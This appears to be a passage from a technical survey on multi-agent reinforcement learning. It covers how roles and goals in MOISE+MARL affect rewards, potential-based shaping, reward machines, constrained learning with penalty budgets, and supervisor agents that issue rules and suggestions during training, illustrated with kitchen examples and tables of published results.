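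The published code, mma_wrapper, works differently. When a rule has a weight of 1, the code replaces the agent's chosen action with one that the rule allows. When the weight is strictly between −1 and 1, the rule affects only the reward, and no random draw switches a mask on or off. By default, an agent that acts outside the expected actions loses 100 points. An agent that picks an expected action gains 100 times its weight. In the paper, keeping to a role earns nothing, but in the code a server that follows a rule of weight 0.5 gains 50 points per step and could collect 5,000 points over 100 steps without serving a dish.

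### When a bonus displaces the task

Additional rewards can help agents learn behaviour that would take very long to find with the task reward alone. Yang, Meyer and de Nijs warn in *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* that agents then pursue a modified objective, and the best policy for that objective may perform poorly on the original task.

The goal reward guide has this problem too, though it is easy to overlook. Once a history matches a pattern, it keeps matching, as on the server's second trip. Read literally, the formula therefore adds the bonus when the pattern first appears and at every step after that.

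In an example kitchen episode of 100 steps, each dish earns 20 points. The assistant has an obligation to get the ingredients ready beside the stove, with a bonus of 1, so each reward for meeting it is 1 / 0.1 = 10 points. A careful team has the first ingredients ready at step 20 and then serves five dishes. In a hurried team, the assistant dumps everything beside the stove by step 5, which matches the pattern but spoils the food, so the team serves nothing.

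| | Careful team | Hurried team |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 5 × 20 = 100 | 0 |
| Goal bonus, paid at every step | 81 × 10 = 810 | 96 × 10 = 960 |
| Total | 910 | 960 |
| Total if the bonus is paid only once | 110 | 10 |

Training agents to maximise the total favours the team that serves nothing. Once the ingredients are ready, agents receive the bonus whatever they do, so it gives them no reason to stop serving. The harm comes from rewarding them for being early, at 10 points per step, or half the reward for a dish. The hurried team gains 150 points by being 15 steps faster, whatever the length of the episode. If the episode lasted 200 steps and the careful team served ten dishes, its extra 200 points of task reward would outweigh those 150 points. The distortion is therefore worst in short episodes and for goals that agents can reach early by a bad route.

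The mma_wrapper code appears to have the same problem. Each time it calculates the goal bonus, it compares the patterns with the agent's whole history and adds up the bonuses for all that match, without recording which bonuses it has already given. According to the documentation, the wrapper adds this total to the reward after each action, so the agent would receive the bonus for an ordinary pattern repeatedly. A designer can avoid this by writing a small program that checks only the latest step.

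The actual size of the bonus is harder to judge. The documentation describes it as a relative value multiplied by a standard amount, 100 by default, but the function for goals returns only the relative value. The function for roles does multiply by the standard amount. Unless another part of the wrapper corrects for this, a goal with a relative value of 1 adds 1 point to the reward, while a breach of a soft rule subtracts 100.

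Giving the bonus only once per episode would fix the example, but the second dish would then earn nothing extra. Giving it every time the sequence recurs would let an agent whose goal is to pick up a plate collect the bonus repeatedly by picking the plate up and putting it down. At two steps per cycle and 10 points per bonus, the agent would earn 500 points in 100 steps, five times the value of the careful team's dishes.

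### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add guidance for a single agent without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that expresses how much progress it represents. The additional reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward for progress and loses it for going backwards. For example, if holding a plate has a potential of 10 and empty hands have a potential of 0, then with γ = 1 the agent gains 10 for picking the plate up and loses 10 for putting it down, so the cycle adds nothing to its total reward.

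The proof is short. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of the additional rewards is

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence the state in which it starts, so shaping shifts the total for every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. For any additional reward that depends on the state, action and next state but does not have this form, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy.

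Now give the kitchen a potential of 10 once the ingredients are ready, 0 before that, and 0 at the end, with γ = 0.99. The additional rewards are:

| | Careful team | Hurried team |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients become ready | +9.9 at step 20 | +9.9 at step 5 |
| Each later step before the last | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Last step | −10 | −10 |
| Total, discounted to the start | 0 | 0 |

The small deduction at each later step cancels the advantage of being early. Only the task reward remains, so the careful team wins by five dishes to none. The method can still speed up learning because the assistant receives a signal as soon as the ingredients are ready, rather than waiting for a delivery. If the designer forgets to reset the potential at the end, a team that has reached the goal keeps up to 10 points. This is worth half a dish, which is enough to decide between two options with similar rewards.

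In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the result to several agents, showing that shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Shaping shifts each agent's total reward by a constant, whatever the agents do, so it doesn't change how much an agent gains or loses by switching policies.

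The agents may still end up in a different equilibrium. Suppose the cook and the delivery agent earn 10 points if both use the left-hand counter, 8 if both use the right-hand one, and nothing if they choose different counters. Both matching choices are equilibria because neither agent gains by switching alone. A potential that favours the right-hand counter draws early exploration there, and the agents may settle for 8 points. One that favours the left-hand counter could guide them to 10. In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) argue that shaping for several agents must preserve the strategic structure of the problem as well as speed up learning, and they propose a method that produces the shaping automatically.

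The guarantee makes potential-based shaping useful for giving hints but poorly suited to imposing requirements. Suppose the designer wants every dish on the left-hand counter for hygiene, which the task reward does not include. If the joint policy with the highest return uses the right-hand counter, it will still be the best after shaping. Binding obligations and role penalties have to change which joint policy is best. MOISE+MARL's ordinary bonuses can do this, but they bring the distortions described above. It seems sensible for a designer to decide whether each goal is a means of completing the task or is wanted for its own sake.

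### Reward machines

A potential needs a state, but a goal in MOISE+MARL depends on the history. An agent that sees only the current counter cannot tell whether it has already earned the bonus for chopping. Reward machines, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), offer a compact memory for this purpose. A reward machine is a small diagram of stages. Certain events move it from one stage to another, and each move has its own reward. For the kitchen, it could be:

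| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ready | Ingredients chopped | Chopped | 1 |
| Chopped | Ingredients cooked | Cooked | 1 |
| Cooked | Dish put on a plate | Plated | 1 |
| Plated | Dish delivered | Nothing ready | 20 |

Any other event leaves the machine at its current stage. Chopping twice in a row earns the reward only once, and chopping after the food is cooked earns nothing. Delivery returns the machine to its starting stage, so the team can earn rewards for the next dish. The same reset would fix the pattern that let a server deliver an empty plate on its second trip. In the 100-step episode, the careful team would earn 5 × 23 = 115 points and the hurried team at most 1.

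The software adds the current stage to what the agent observes. The reward then depends only on this enlarged current state, as standard learning algorithms assume. In a team, the server may not observe the event that moves the machine to a new stage, so the designer has to announce the stage to everyone or give each agent a machine based on events that agent can observe.

Stages can also have potentials. Suppose these are 0, 5, 10 and 15, in the order of the table, and replace the three rewards of 1. With γ = 1, the team gains 5 points for each of the first three moves. When it delivers the dish, it earns 20 for the dish but loses 15. The stage rewards give the team part of the dish's reward early, and the best joint policy stays the same.

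Reward machines can express the sequences and choices in a MOISE+ plan, which MOISE+MARL leaves implicit. Goals that agents may reach in any order are more awkward to express, because the machine needs a stage for every combination of finished and unfinished goals, which means 8 stages for three goals and 1,024 for ten.

### One penalty, several agents

Soulé and colleagues add the role penalty to the reward that the whole team shares. If the server incurs a penalty of 10 for chopping an onion, the chef and the assistant also lose 10. The learning algorithm then makes whatever they were doing at the time a little less likely, even if the chef was stirring the soup correctly.

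Over enough episodes, much of this averages out. If the server breaks its role equally often whatever the chef does, its penalties affect all of the chef's actions equally and do not change which action looks best. They still make learning noisier. Suppose each of three agents breaks its role on 10% of steps, independently of the others. The penalties caused by any one agent have a variance of 10² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9, and the total has a variance of 27. Two thirds of the variation in the penalty each agent receives therefore comes from the other agents' conduct. With ten agents, the share is 90%.

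One agent's breach of its role often depends on what another agent does, so penalising both can be useful. If the server leaves its role because the chef is blocking the aisle, penalising the chef as well may train the chef to move. But a shared penalty can also train the wrong behaviour. If the server mishandles every finished dish, the chef can reduce the team's penalties by cooking less.

COMA, which Soulé and colleagues used for cyberdefence, reduces the noise by estimating how much each agent's action contributed to the team's reward. It compares what happened with what it would expect if that agent had acted differently and the others had acted the same. MAPPO, used in the kitchen, does not make this comparison.

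The same choice arises in teams of language models. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an organisation in which a chief executive agent hires specialists and writes a role description for each. The system can record separate rewards for different agents, but the training adds them up and gives every agent the same credit or blame. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training teams of language models, lets a designer define a separate reward function for each role, which can combine the quality of the role's own output with the quality of the final result.

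A designer could do something similar in MOISE+MARL, since mma_wrapper calculates the role term from one agent's history and action. But penalising only the offender would give the agents different rewards, and the problem would no longer be a Dec-POMDP. Soulé and colleagues chose that model partly because a common reward encourages agents to collaborate. A server that is penalised alone for its breaches but shares the reward for dishes may learn to leave risky work to others.

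### Budgets instead of fixed penalties

A fixed penalty has to be the right size, whichever agents receive it. If a breach deducts 1 point but helps the team serve an extra dish worth 20, agents will learn to break their roles. If it deducts 1,000, they may learn to do almost nothing. The designer has to choose the size by hand in MOISE+MARL's formula.

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer set a budget for violations and adjusts the penalty during training. The aim is to maximise the expected reward J_R while keeping the expected cost J_C, such as the number of breaches per episode, at or below a limit d. The usual method trains the agents on

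J_R − β(J_C − d),

where β, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. After each episode with measured cost C, the algorithm updates the price:

β ← max(0, β + α(C − d)).

Suppose the limit is 2 breaches per episode, the step size α is 0.1 and the penalty per breach starts at 0. If the next four episodes contain 12, 7, 3 and 1 breaches, the penalty rises to 1.0, 1.5 and 1.6, then falls to 1.5. It rises after an episode with more than 2 breaches and falls after one with fewer. If it settles at a steady value, the average number of breaches is within the limit, though a single episode can still exceed it.

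*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) tests this approach with CA-MAMBA, a method whose agents learn mostly inside a learned simulator of their environment. In one set of tasks, several agents each control some joints of a simulated robot. The reward encourages movement, and each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. The cost limit is 25 per episode. The paper compares CA-MAMBA with two methods that have no learned simulator: MAPPO-Lagrangian, which also adjusts a penalty weight, and MACPO, which tries to respect the cost limit in every policy update. Each table cell gives the average reward, then the average cost.

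| Method | Steps in the environment | Ant, 2 agents | Ant, 4 agents | HalfCheetah, 2 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA-MAMBA | 1 million | 1,836 / 17.4 | 1,574 / 0.5 | 2,527 / 16.6 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | 439 / 0.1 | 562 / 0.3 | 791 / 0.2 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 10 million | 1,580 / 1.4 | 1,866 / 0.1 | 1,141 / 0.0 |
| MACPO | 1 million | 268 / 0.2 | 374 / 0.3 | 207 / 0.0 |
| MACPO | 10 million | 798 / 10.5 | 1,287 / 23.6 | 1,374 / 22.0 |

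All the averages are within the budget. The very low costs after 1 million steps came from robots that had not yet learned to move fast enough to break the limit. CA-MAMBA's results also depend on when they are measured. With two agents controlling the Ant, its average cost reached 82.9 after 800,000 steps, more than three times the budget, before falling to 17.4. Each average covers two or three runs, which varied considerably.

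Shmueli and Shperberg also compared learned and fixed prices in a StarCraft battle between two sides of eight soldiers. The cost was the number of soldiers lost, and the budget was zero. They put reward and cost on a common scale, so that a price of 1 gives them equal weight. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

| Price of cost | Average cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Learned (had reached 0.54) | 2.05 | 95% |
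| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

With the penalty set at 5, the agents learned to avoid combat until time ran out. The cost also counts surviving soldiers if enemies remain, so the agents incurred the maximum cost as well as losing every battle. The kitchen equivalent would be a server that stands still because every movement risks a breach.

No penalty met the limit of zero, and the learned penalty did slightly worse than the best fixed one. On HalfCheetah with a tighter limit of 5, the learned penalty rose too slowly and the limit was exceeded by a factor of 3.6, while a fixed penalty of 1 met it with about the same reward. A step size ten times larger met the limit, but the reward was 25% lower. Adjusting the penalty automatically therefore means that the designer has to choose the right step size instead of the right penalty. The common scale may be the more useful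 idea for role penalties, because a penalty of 10 matters much more when a dish is worth 20 than when it is worth 200.

A budget is unsuitable for a rule that agents must never break. Shmueli and Shperberg recommend adding a shield wherever a single violation would be unacceptable.

Their experiments also penalise every agent for the whole team's breaches, so the penalty still doesn't show which agent is responsible. A team limit of 6 breaches is met even if the server commits all 6. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, give each agent its own limit and multiplier, as in a wireless network where every transmitter has a separate transmission budget. A server with a limit of 2 could not then use up the chef's allowance, and the penalty for its breaches would rise without affecting the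 chef's. Agents exchange multipliers only with immediate neighbours, since the values can reveal private information.

Separate penalty weights only partly separate the agents' responsibility for violations. In Dai and colleagues' method, each agent updates its policy using an estimate that includes nearby agents' rewards and weighted constraints as well as its own. The chef would therefore still have a reason to stay out of the server's way, but it would also still be penalised somewhat for an onion that the server chopped.

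## Supervising agents that issue rules while others learn

In MOISE+MARL, the designer writes the roles and goals before training starts, and they stay fixed throughout. This works for rules the designer is sure of, such as who may touch the stove, but less well when the right rule depends on how busy the system is, such as how many orders a server should accept before passing some to a colleague. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Automated Supervision*, Zhang, Abdallah and Lesser (2008) leave such rules to supervisors, agents that monitor groups of learners and issue new instructions during training. The designer writes the procedure that produces the rules without knowing in advance what they will be.

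### Reports, rules and suggestions

The learning agents, or workers, form a network in which each one deals only with its neighbours. The framework sorts them into clusters, for instance by distance, and gives each cluster a supervisor, which may itself be a worker. A large system can add supervisors of supervisors. Supervision proceeds in rounds:

1. The workers act and learn for a fixed period without contacting their supervisor.
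2. Each worker reports a summary of its recent situation and its average reward.
3. The supervisor combines the reports into a summary of its cluster and exchanges it with the supervisors of neighbouring clusters.
4. Using this wider view, it sends its workers rules and suggestions.
5. The workers apply them until new ones arrive.

A rule ⟨c, F⟩ forbids the actions in F in every state that meets condition c. It is an action mask whose content can change from round to round. A suggestion ⟨c, A, d⟩ encourages or discourages the actions in A, depending on its degree d, from −1 to 1. Workers must obey rules, so an incorrect rule can lock them into inefficient behaviour. Suggestions are for preferences that may turn out to be wrong.

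With several levels of supervision, instructions can conflict. Rules take priority over suggestions. If two rules conflict, Zhang and colleagues apply the more restrictive one, and if suggestions conflict, they add the strongest positive degree to the strongest negative one. They do not automatically favour the higher supervisor, because that supervisor sees more of the system but in less detail.

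### How a worker merges instructions with its own policy

Let π(s, a) be the probability that the worker's learned policy gives to action a in state s. The worker acts on adjusted probabilities π′ instead:

- π′(s, a) = 0 if a rule forbids a in s;
- π′(s, a) = π(s, a) + π(s, a) · η(s) · d if d is zero or negative;
- π′(s, a) = π(s, a) + (1 − π(s, a)) · η(s) · d if d is positive.

The factor η(s) = k / (k + visits(s)) is the worker's receptivity. It starts at 1 and falls as the worker visits the state more often. The constant k was 1,000 in the later experiments.

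Suppose a worker keeps a new task with probability 0.6, passes it east with probability 0.3 and passes it west with probability 0.1. Its supervisor suggests west with degree 0.5. If the worker's own policy did not change, the suggestion would have this effect:

| Earlier visits to the state | Receptivity | Adjusted value for west |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.325 |
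| 9,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.145 |

The adjusted values no longer add up to 1, so the software replaces them with the closest valid set of probabilities. On the first visit the values are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.55, which add up to 1.45. Subtracting 0.15 from each gives 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, so the worker now passes the task west four times as often as before.

This last step can give forbidden actions a positive probability. If a rule forbids keeping the task, the values are 0, 0.3 and 0.1, which sum to 0.4 instead of 1. The closest valid set by Euclidean distance adds 0.2 to each, so the worker keeps the task 20% of the time despite the rule. The software presumably adjusts only the permitted actions, but the published formula omits that restriction and also guarantees every action a minimum probability. Anyone who wants binding rules would have to add the restriction.

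### Clusters formed by negotiation

The early framework needed a designer to draw the clusters. Zhang, Lesser and Abdallah (2010), in *Self-Organization for Coordinating Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, let the agents form them during training. The idea is to put workers that strongly affect one another under the same supervisor. The strength of worker k's effect on worker j is

g(k, j) = Σₑ p(e) Σₛ p(s | e) V(s),

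where e is an event that k causes, p(e) is how often it happens, p(s | e) is the chance that it leaves j in state s, and V(s) is the reward j can expect there. Say 30% of j's tasks come from k and they leave j in states worth −50 on average. The effect is −15. Another neighbour that supplies 10% of the tasks, leaving j in states worth −20, has an effect of −2. A supervisor would do more good by coordinating j with k. The clustering uses the absolute size of the effect, so workers that cooperate well also stay together.

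At the start, every agent supervises only itself. Supervisors then trade workers along the borders of their clusters. A seller announces how much interaction its cluster would lose by giving up certain workers, neighbouring supervisors bid if they would gain more than that, and the seller accepts the best bid. If the seller's cluster loses 2 and the buyer's gains 15, the total interaction within clusters rises by 13. Since each transfer raises this total, trading eventually stops, though a larger reshuffle may still be able to improve the result. A limit on cluster size prevents one supervisor from taking every agent.

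### Results with 324 workers

The test task was load sharing. Each of 324 workers in an 18-by-18 grid could add an incoming task to its own queue or pass it to a neighbour, and its reward was higher the sooner the task would be finished. A task took 10 time units on average, so the grid could complete 32.4 tasks per unit. About 29 arrived per unit, nearly 90% of capacity. Under "side load" they all went to 36 workers at the middles of the four sides, and under "corner load" to 64 workers in one corner.

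Supervisors used simple heuristics. They issued rules requiring any worker with more than its cluster's average load to pass new tasks on, which evened out the load within the cluster. They also issued suggestions encouraging workers to send tasks towards less busy clusters. Zhang and colleagues counted a system as converged once its average service time, from a task's arrival to its completion, varied by less than 2.5% of the mean. The figures are in time units, averaged over ten runs.

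| Organisation | Side load: converged at | Side load: service time | Corner load: converged at | Corner load: service time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 13,000 | 33.5 | Never | – |
| Fixed clusters of 9 | 10,000 | 29.1 | Never | – |
| Fixed clusters of 36 | 8,500 | 29.3 | 12,500 | 44.9 |
| Negotiated clusters | 6,500 | 29.0 | 10,500 | 42.9 |

Under side load, negotiated supervision halved the time to convergence. All three supervised systems finished tasks about 13% faster than the unsupervised one, and the differences among the three were smaller than the variation between runs. The shape of the organisation therefore affected how quickly the system converged much more than its final performance.

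Under corner load, supervision determined whether the system settled at all. Without it, workers in the crowded corner did not learn quickly enough where the idle workers were, and tasks circulated there while the queues grew. Clusters of nine did not help, because some supervisors of overloaded clusters saw even busier neighbours, concluded that their own workers had spare capacity, and gave instructions that made the learning worse. The negotiated clusters grew to an average of 25 workers, compared with 14.5 under side load.

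### Steering through actions or through rewards

The methods described so far use action shaping, in which the supervisor changes what a worker does without changing its learning update. Zhang and colleagues chose it because extra rewards might distract workers from the real task and would permanently affect what they learned, whereas a supervisor can withdraw an instruction at any time. Zhu, Zhang and Lesser (2013) tested the alternative, reward shaping, in *Combining Dynamic Reward Shaping and Action Shaping for Coordinating Multi-Agent Learning*.

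Their supervisors send the same rules and suggestions, but the worker converts them into rewards. If an action normally earns r, following a suggestion of degree d adds |r| · η(s) · d, and breaking a rule subtracts |r|. For example, an action that normally earns −40 earns −80 if it breaks a rule, and −20 if it follows a new suggestion of degree 0.5. These adjustments are not potential-based, so they can change which policy is best.

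In a grid world with a trap, a robot moves as intended 80% of the time and slips sideways otherwise. A rule can forbid stepping towards the trap, but the squares beside it remain dangerous because the robot may slip. If the supervisor instead increases the penalty for entering the trap, ordinary learning lowers the value of the squares around it, and the robot begins to keep its distance. However, if the trap moves, the lowered values persist until the robot has relearned them, whereas a supervisor can cancel a rule at once.

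Zhu and colleagues also combined the methods, so that the worker receives both kinds of guidance. Rules on its actions fade with experience, since a forbidden action has probability (1 − η(s)) · π(s, a) rather than 0. After 1,000 visits to a state, the worker takes the forbidden action half as often as its own policy would. By then it should have learned from the rewards to avoid the action. This may help learning, but a designer could not use it for a rule that must hold permanently.

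The experiment used 729 workers in 81 fixed clusters of nine, with tasks arriving at the boundary, the centre or a corner of the grid. Each table cell gives the time of convergence, then the average service time when the combined method converged.

| Guidance | Boundary | Centre | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,500 / 60.2 | 18,500 / 62.8 | 29,000 / 129.2 |
| Actions | 15,000 / 39.9 | 11,000 / 39.3 | 16,000 / 52.0 |
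| Rewards | 12,500 / 35.0 | 10,000 / 34.7 | 15,500 / 44.7 |
| Both | 8,500 / 30.4 | 9,000 / 33.3 | 12,000 / 41.8 |

Action shaping was ahead at first because it took effect immediately, but reward shaping soon overtook it. The combined method converged 10% to 32% sooner than reward shaping alone.

These comparisons stop early, but in a technical-report version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues also give service times for the moment when the slowest system converged. Under boundary load these were 25.6 with reward shaping, 28.3 with both methods, 29.1 with action shaping and 32.2 with no guidance. Under centre load the three guided systems were nearly equal, at 31.0 to 31.6. For these two loads, the figures in the two versions agree wherever they cover the same moment, so the later figures probably come from the same runs. The combination of both methods converged first, but under boundary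 load its service time was eventually about 10% longer than with reward shaping alone. Zhu and colleagues do not discuss this in either version.

The evidence favours rules that change rewards for lasting quality and rules that restrict actions for a quick start, at least in load sharing, where a crowded state usually has other crowded states next to it. It is less clear that changing rewards would work better where the actions around a forbidden one are harmless, since agents would learn little about neighbouring states from the penalty.

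### Learning which constraints to apply

The supervisors above follow fixed heuristics, but in Lau, Lee and Hsu's *Coordination Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2012), the upper level also learns. An expert writes a list of coordination constraints, each forbidding certain combinations of actions by several agents. At every step, the upper level chooses which constraints to switch on, and the lower level picks the best joint action they allow. Both levels learn from the task reward.

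In one soccer situation, three players have 5, 4 and 2 possible actions, or 40 combinations. Forbidding passes that an opponent could easily intercept removes 14 of them. This constraint would be a mistake if the receiver stood in front of the goal, where a risky pass may be worth trying, so the upper level has to learn when to lift it. Because a single central controller chooses all the players' actions, it can forbid combinations that separate masks for each player cannot.

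K constraints can be switched on or off in 2ᴷ ways, and learning separate action values for each would be impractical. Lau and colleagues need only one set of values for the lower level, because a joint action has the same consequences whichever constraints are active. The upper level also ignores any constraint that the agents could not break in the current state. For example, only the player with the ball can make a bad pass.

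In small soccer games of two players against one, learned constraints raised the final win rate from 90.6% to 94.9% against a random opponent, from 75.0% to 80.4% against a defensive one and from 49.7% to 57.3% against an aggressive one. The gains were much larger in a battle game with ten soldiers on the learning side. These are win rates over 10,000 episodes, averaged over ten runs:

| Constraints | 10 aggressive enemies | 13 unpredictable enemies | 13 aggressive enemies | 5 unpredictable enemies of double strength |
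|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On single agents only | 69.8% | 29.1% | 16.9% | 22.5% |
| Also permanent rules against collisions | 66.6% | 27.6% | 17.3% | 16.4% |
| Also team constraints, switched on by learning | 92.6% | 76.1% | 27.1% | 37.1% |

The learner without constraints rarely saw a victory. Since every step cost it 0.1 points, it learned to lose as fast as possible.

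Lau and colleagues conclude that permanent constraints can restrict a team too much and that learning when to apply them is valuable. The battle results only partly support this. The permanent constraints dealt with collisions, while the switchable ones dealt with formation and with protecting wounded soldiers, so the team in the last row may have done better because it had better advice rather than because it learned when to apply it. A team with all the constraints permanently on would have separated the two explanations, but the paper does not include one.

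### Rules learned from failures

Scott DeLoach's group at Kansas State University worked instead on which agent should get which job. *Leveraging Organizational Guidance Policies with Learning to Self-Tune Multiagent Systems*, by Harmon, DeLoach and colleagues, uses guidance policies, which are rules that a system follows unless they block its goal. When an agent fails at a job, the software looks for the most general description of the situation that covers the failure without covering too many successes, then adds a policy against that assignment in such situations. In a kitchen, it might learn not to assign the server to cook, but it would still make that assignment if the chef were away.

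One test simulated robots that search for bombs and defuse them. A robot with a small gripper always failed on large bombs. Across 1,000 runs, it failed 14,879 times when the software assigned jobs at random, and once when the software learned how to assign them. Random assignment is a weak baseline, but in a simulated conference-reviewing system, the learned rules did no worse than rules an expert had written.

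A second bomb-disposal test, in which two patrolling robots had trouble with the same area, went less well. The large patroller failed 133 times in 1,000 runs without learning and 12 times with it, but 102 times in a further 1,000 runs that started with the accumulated rules. Harmon and colleagues suspect that when the rules blocked every candidate, the software suspended all the rules at once, including the useful ones. They propose ranking the rules by confidence and suspending the least certain first. MOISE+MARL designers who want a fallback for contradictory roles would also have to decide which rule to suspend.

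### The price of supervision

Sending reports and instructions requires extra messages. In the 2010 study, negotiated supervision raised the number of messages per task by 13% under side load, from 5.8 to 6.6. In the 2013 study, the combined method raised it by 22% under boundary load and left it almost unchanged under corner load. These counts include the messages that carry the tasks, so better routing can offset some of the messages that supervision adds.

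Delay is probably more serious. Workers in the 2010 study reported every 500 time units, long enough to complete 50 average tasks in sequence, so a supervisor's information could be well out of date before its next instructions arrived. However, the negotiated system converged under side load after only 13 such rounds, so occasional guidance was enough when the pattern of arrivals stayed the same. None of these load-sharing experiments changed that pattern during a run.

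Summaries can also hide an overloaded worker. Suppose one worker in a cluster of nine has 64 tasks and the others have one each, for an average of 8. If every worker in the next cluster has 9, the first supervisor concludes that the next cluster is busier and discourages its workers from passing tasks there. Yet the overloaded worker may be on the border, next to a worker with a far shorter queue. Larger clusters show a supervisor more of the system, but Zhang and colleagues point out that they also lose detail and group together workers that have little to do with each other.

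Yu (2018), in *The Price of Governance*, tried to calculate the best compromise between agreement and communication cost. Agents in a 30-by-30 grid had to agree on a common action, and each cluster had a governor at its centre. Yu measured the share of agents that had not joined the consensus, x, and the communication cost as a fraction of that under full central control, y. The cluster size with the lowest √(x² + y²) was 7 by 7. Yu's fitted curve implies that about 66% of agents fail to agree with no supervision, 19% with 7-by-7 clusters and 10% under a single governor. The communication cost of the 7-by-7 clusters is about 13% of the single governor's. This optimum depends on giving disagreement and communication equal weight. If a disagreement meant a collision, larger clusters would be worth the extra communication.

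### Deep networks

The load-sharing workers were small learners that kept a separate record for each of a modest number of states. A brief literature search found no repeat of the supervision experiments with deep neural networks. The closest later work, *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018), also used simple games. It applied rules and suggestions to populations that have to settle on a convention, such as which driver gives way at a junction, and reports that conventions emerged faster than with earlier methods.

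Hierarchies in deep multi-agent research usually divide up the task. In *Hierarchical Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Abstraction* (2018), each agent has a high-level policy and a low-level policy. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes such systems as hierarchies of tasks, in which the lower level handles easily learned tasks and the upper level selects among them less often. A supervisor in the framework of Zhang and colleagues gathers information from several agents and restricts what they try, rather than dividing up the task.

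Two parts of that framework would need to change for deep networks. Receptivity depends on counting visits to each state, but an agent that observes camera images or long lists of measurements rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so the influence of suggestions would hardly fade. The framework also applies rules when a worker chooses an action but not in the learning update, the same arrangement that slowed Huang and Ontañón's half-masked agents on the largest map.

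## Why limits can speed learning and still lower the best result

Supervision halved the time that load-sharing workers needed to settle, and in Lau and colleagues' battle game, agents that almost always lost without coordination constraints often won with them. Yet a limit on behaviour normally removes joint policies and adds none, so any improvement must come from the agents learning better policies among those that remain.

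### The best policy under a restriction

Write J(π) for the expected task reward of a joint policy π. The designed policy space Π_σ is part of Π_joint, the set of all joint policies, so

max J(π) over Π_σ ≤ max J(π) over Π_joint.

The best joint policy that satisfies the specification is also available without it, so adding the specification cannot raise the best achievable result. That result stays the same if at least one of the best unrestricted joint policies satisfies the specification.

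This comparison holds only if both teams have the same information. In MOISE+MARL they may not, because roles depend on an agent's history. With a role that checks its history, the server can avoid delivering plates that aren't full, which a policy based only on the current observation cannot do, so the best reward can rise. The improvement comes from the memory in the role's rules, and an unrestricted server with the same memory could do at least as well.

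### Where the lost reward goes

Let J\* be the highest task reward that any joint policy can earn, J\*_σ the highest within the restriction, and J(π̂) what the trained team actually earns. The team's shortfall is then

J\* − J(π̂) = (J\* − J\*_σ) + (J\*_σ − J(π̂)).

The difference J\* − J\*_σ is the pruning loss, the reward that the restriction rules out. The difference J\*_σ − J(π̂) is the learning loss, the reward that the restriction allows but training fails to find. *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to prepare language models for reinforcement learning, proves this split for a single learner. The proof only adds and subtracts J\*_σ, so it also holds for a team.

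Suppose the best conceivable kitchen team serves 12 dishes per episode, and the best team that keeps to its roles serves 11:

| | Without roles | With roles |
|---|---|---|
| Dishes the trained team serves | 8 | 10 |
| Pruning loss | 0 | 1 |
| Learning loss | 4 | 1 |
| Total shortfall | 4 | 2 |

With the roles, the kitchen loses a dish that no amount of training can recover, but it still ends up better off. A restriction can only raise the pruning loss or leave it at zero, so it improves the final result when it reduces the learning loss by more than it adds to the pruning loss. Nobody knows J\* outside very small problems, so an experiment usually measures the difference between the two trained teams but not how much each loss contributed to it.

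The split is less clear for the softer parts of MOISE+MARL. A badly chosen bonus forbids nothing, so dishes lost because of it count as learning loss. With a constraint hardness below 1, agents can leave their roles, and if they then earn more than J\*_σ, the learning loss is negative.

### Fewer actions to rule out

The clearest mathematical reason to expect faster learning concerns policy iteration, a method for one agent in a fixed environment. In each round, the agent works out the exact value of its current policy, then switches to a better action in every state where one exists. Scherrer (2013), in *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, proves that with n states, k actions in each and a discount factor γ, it finds the best policy after at most

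n(k − 1) × ⌈ (1/(1 − γ)) × log(1/(1 − γ)) ⌉

rounds, where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The idea behind the proof is that after each batch of rounds, the method has discarded at least one inferior action in some state for good. There are at most n(k − 1) such actions to discard, because one has to remain in every state.

With 10 states, 6 actions and γ = 0.9, the limit is 50 × 24 = 1,200 rounds. A role that leaves 2 actions per state reduces the limit fivefold, to 10 × 24 = 240 rounds. The number of policies falls by a much larger factor.

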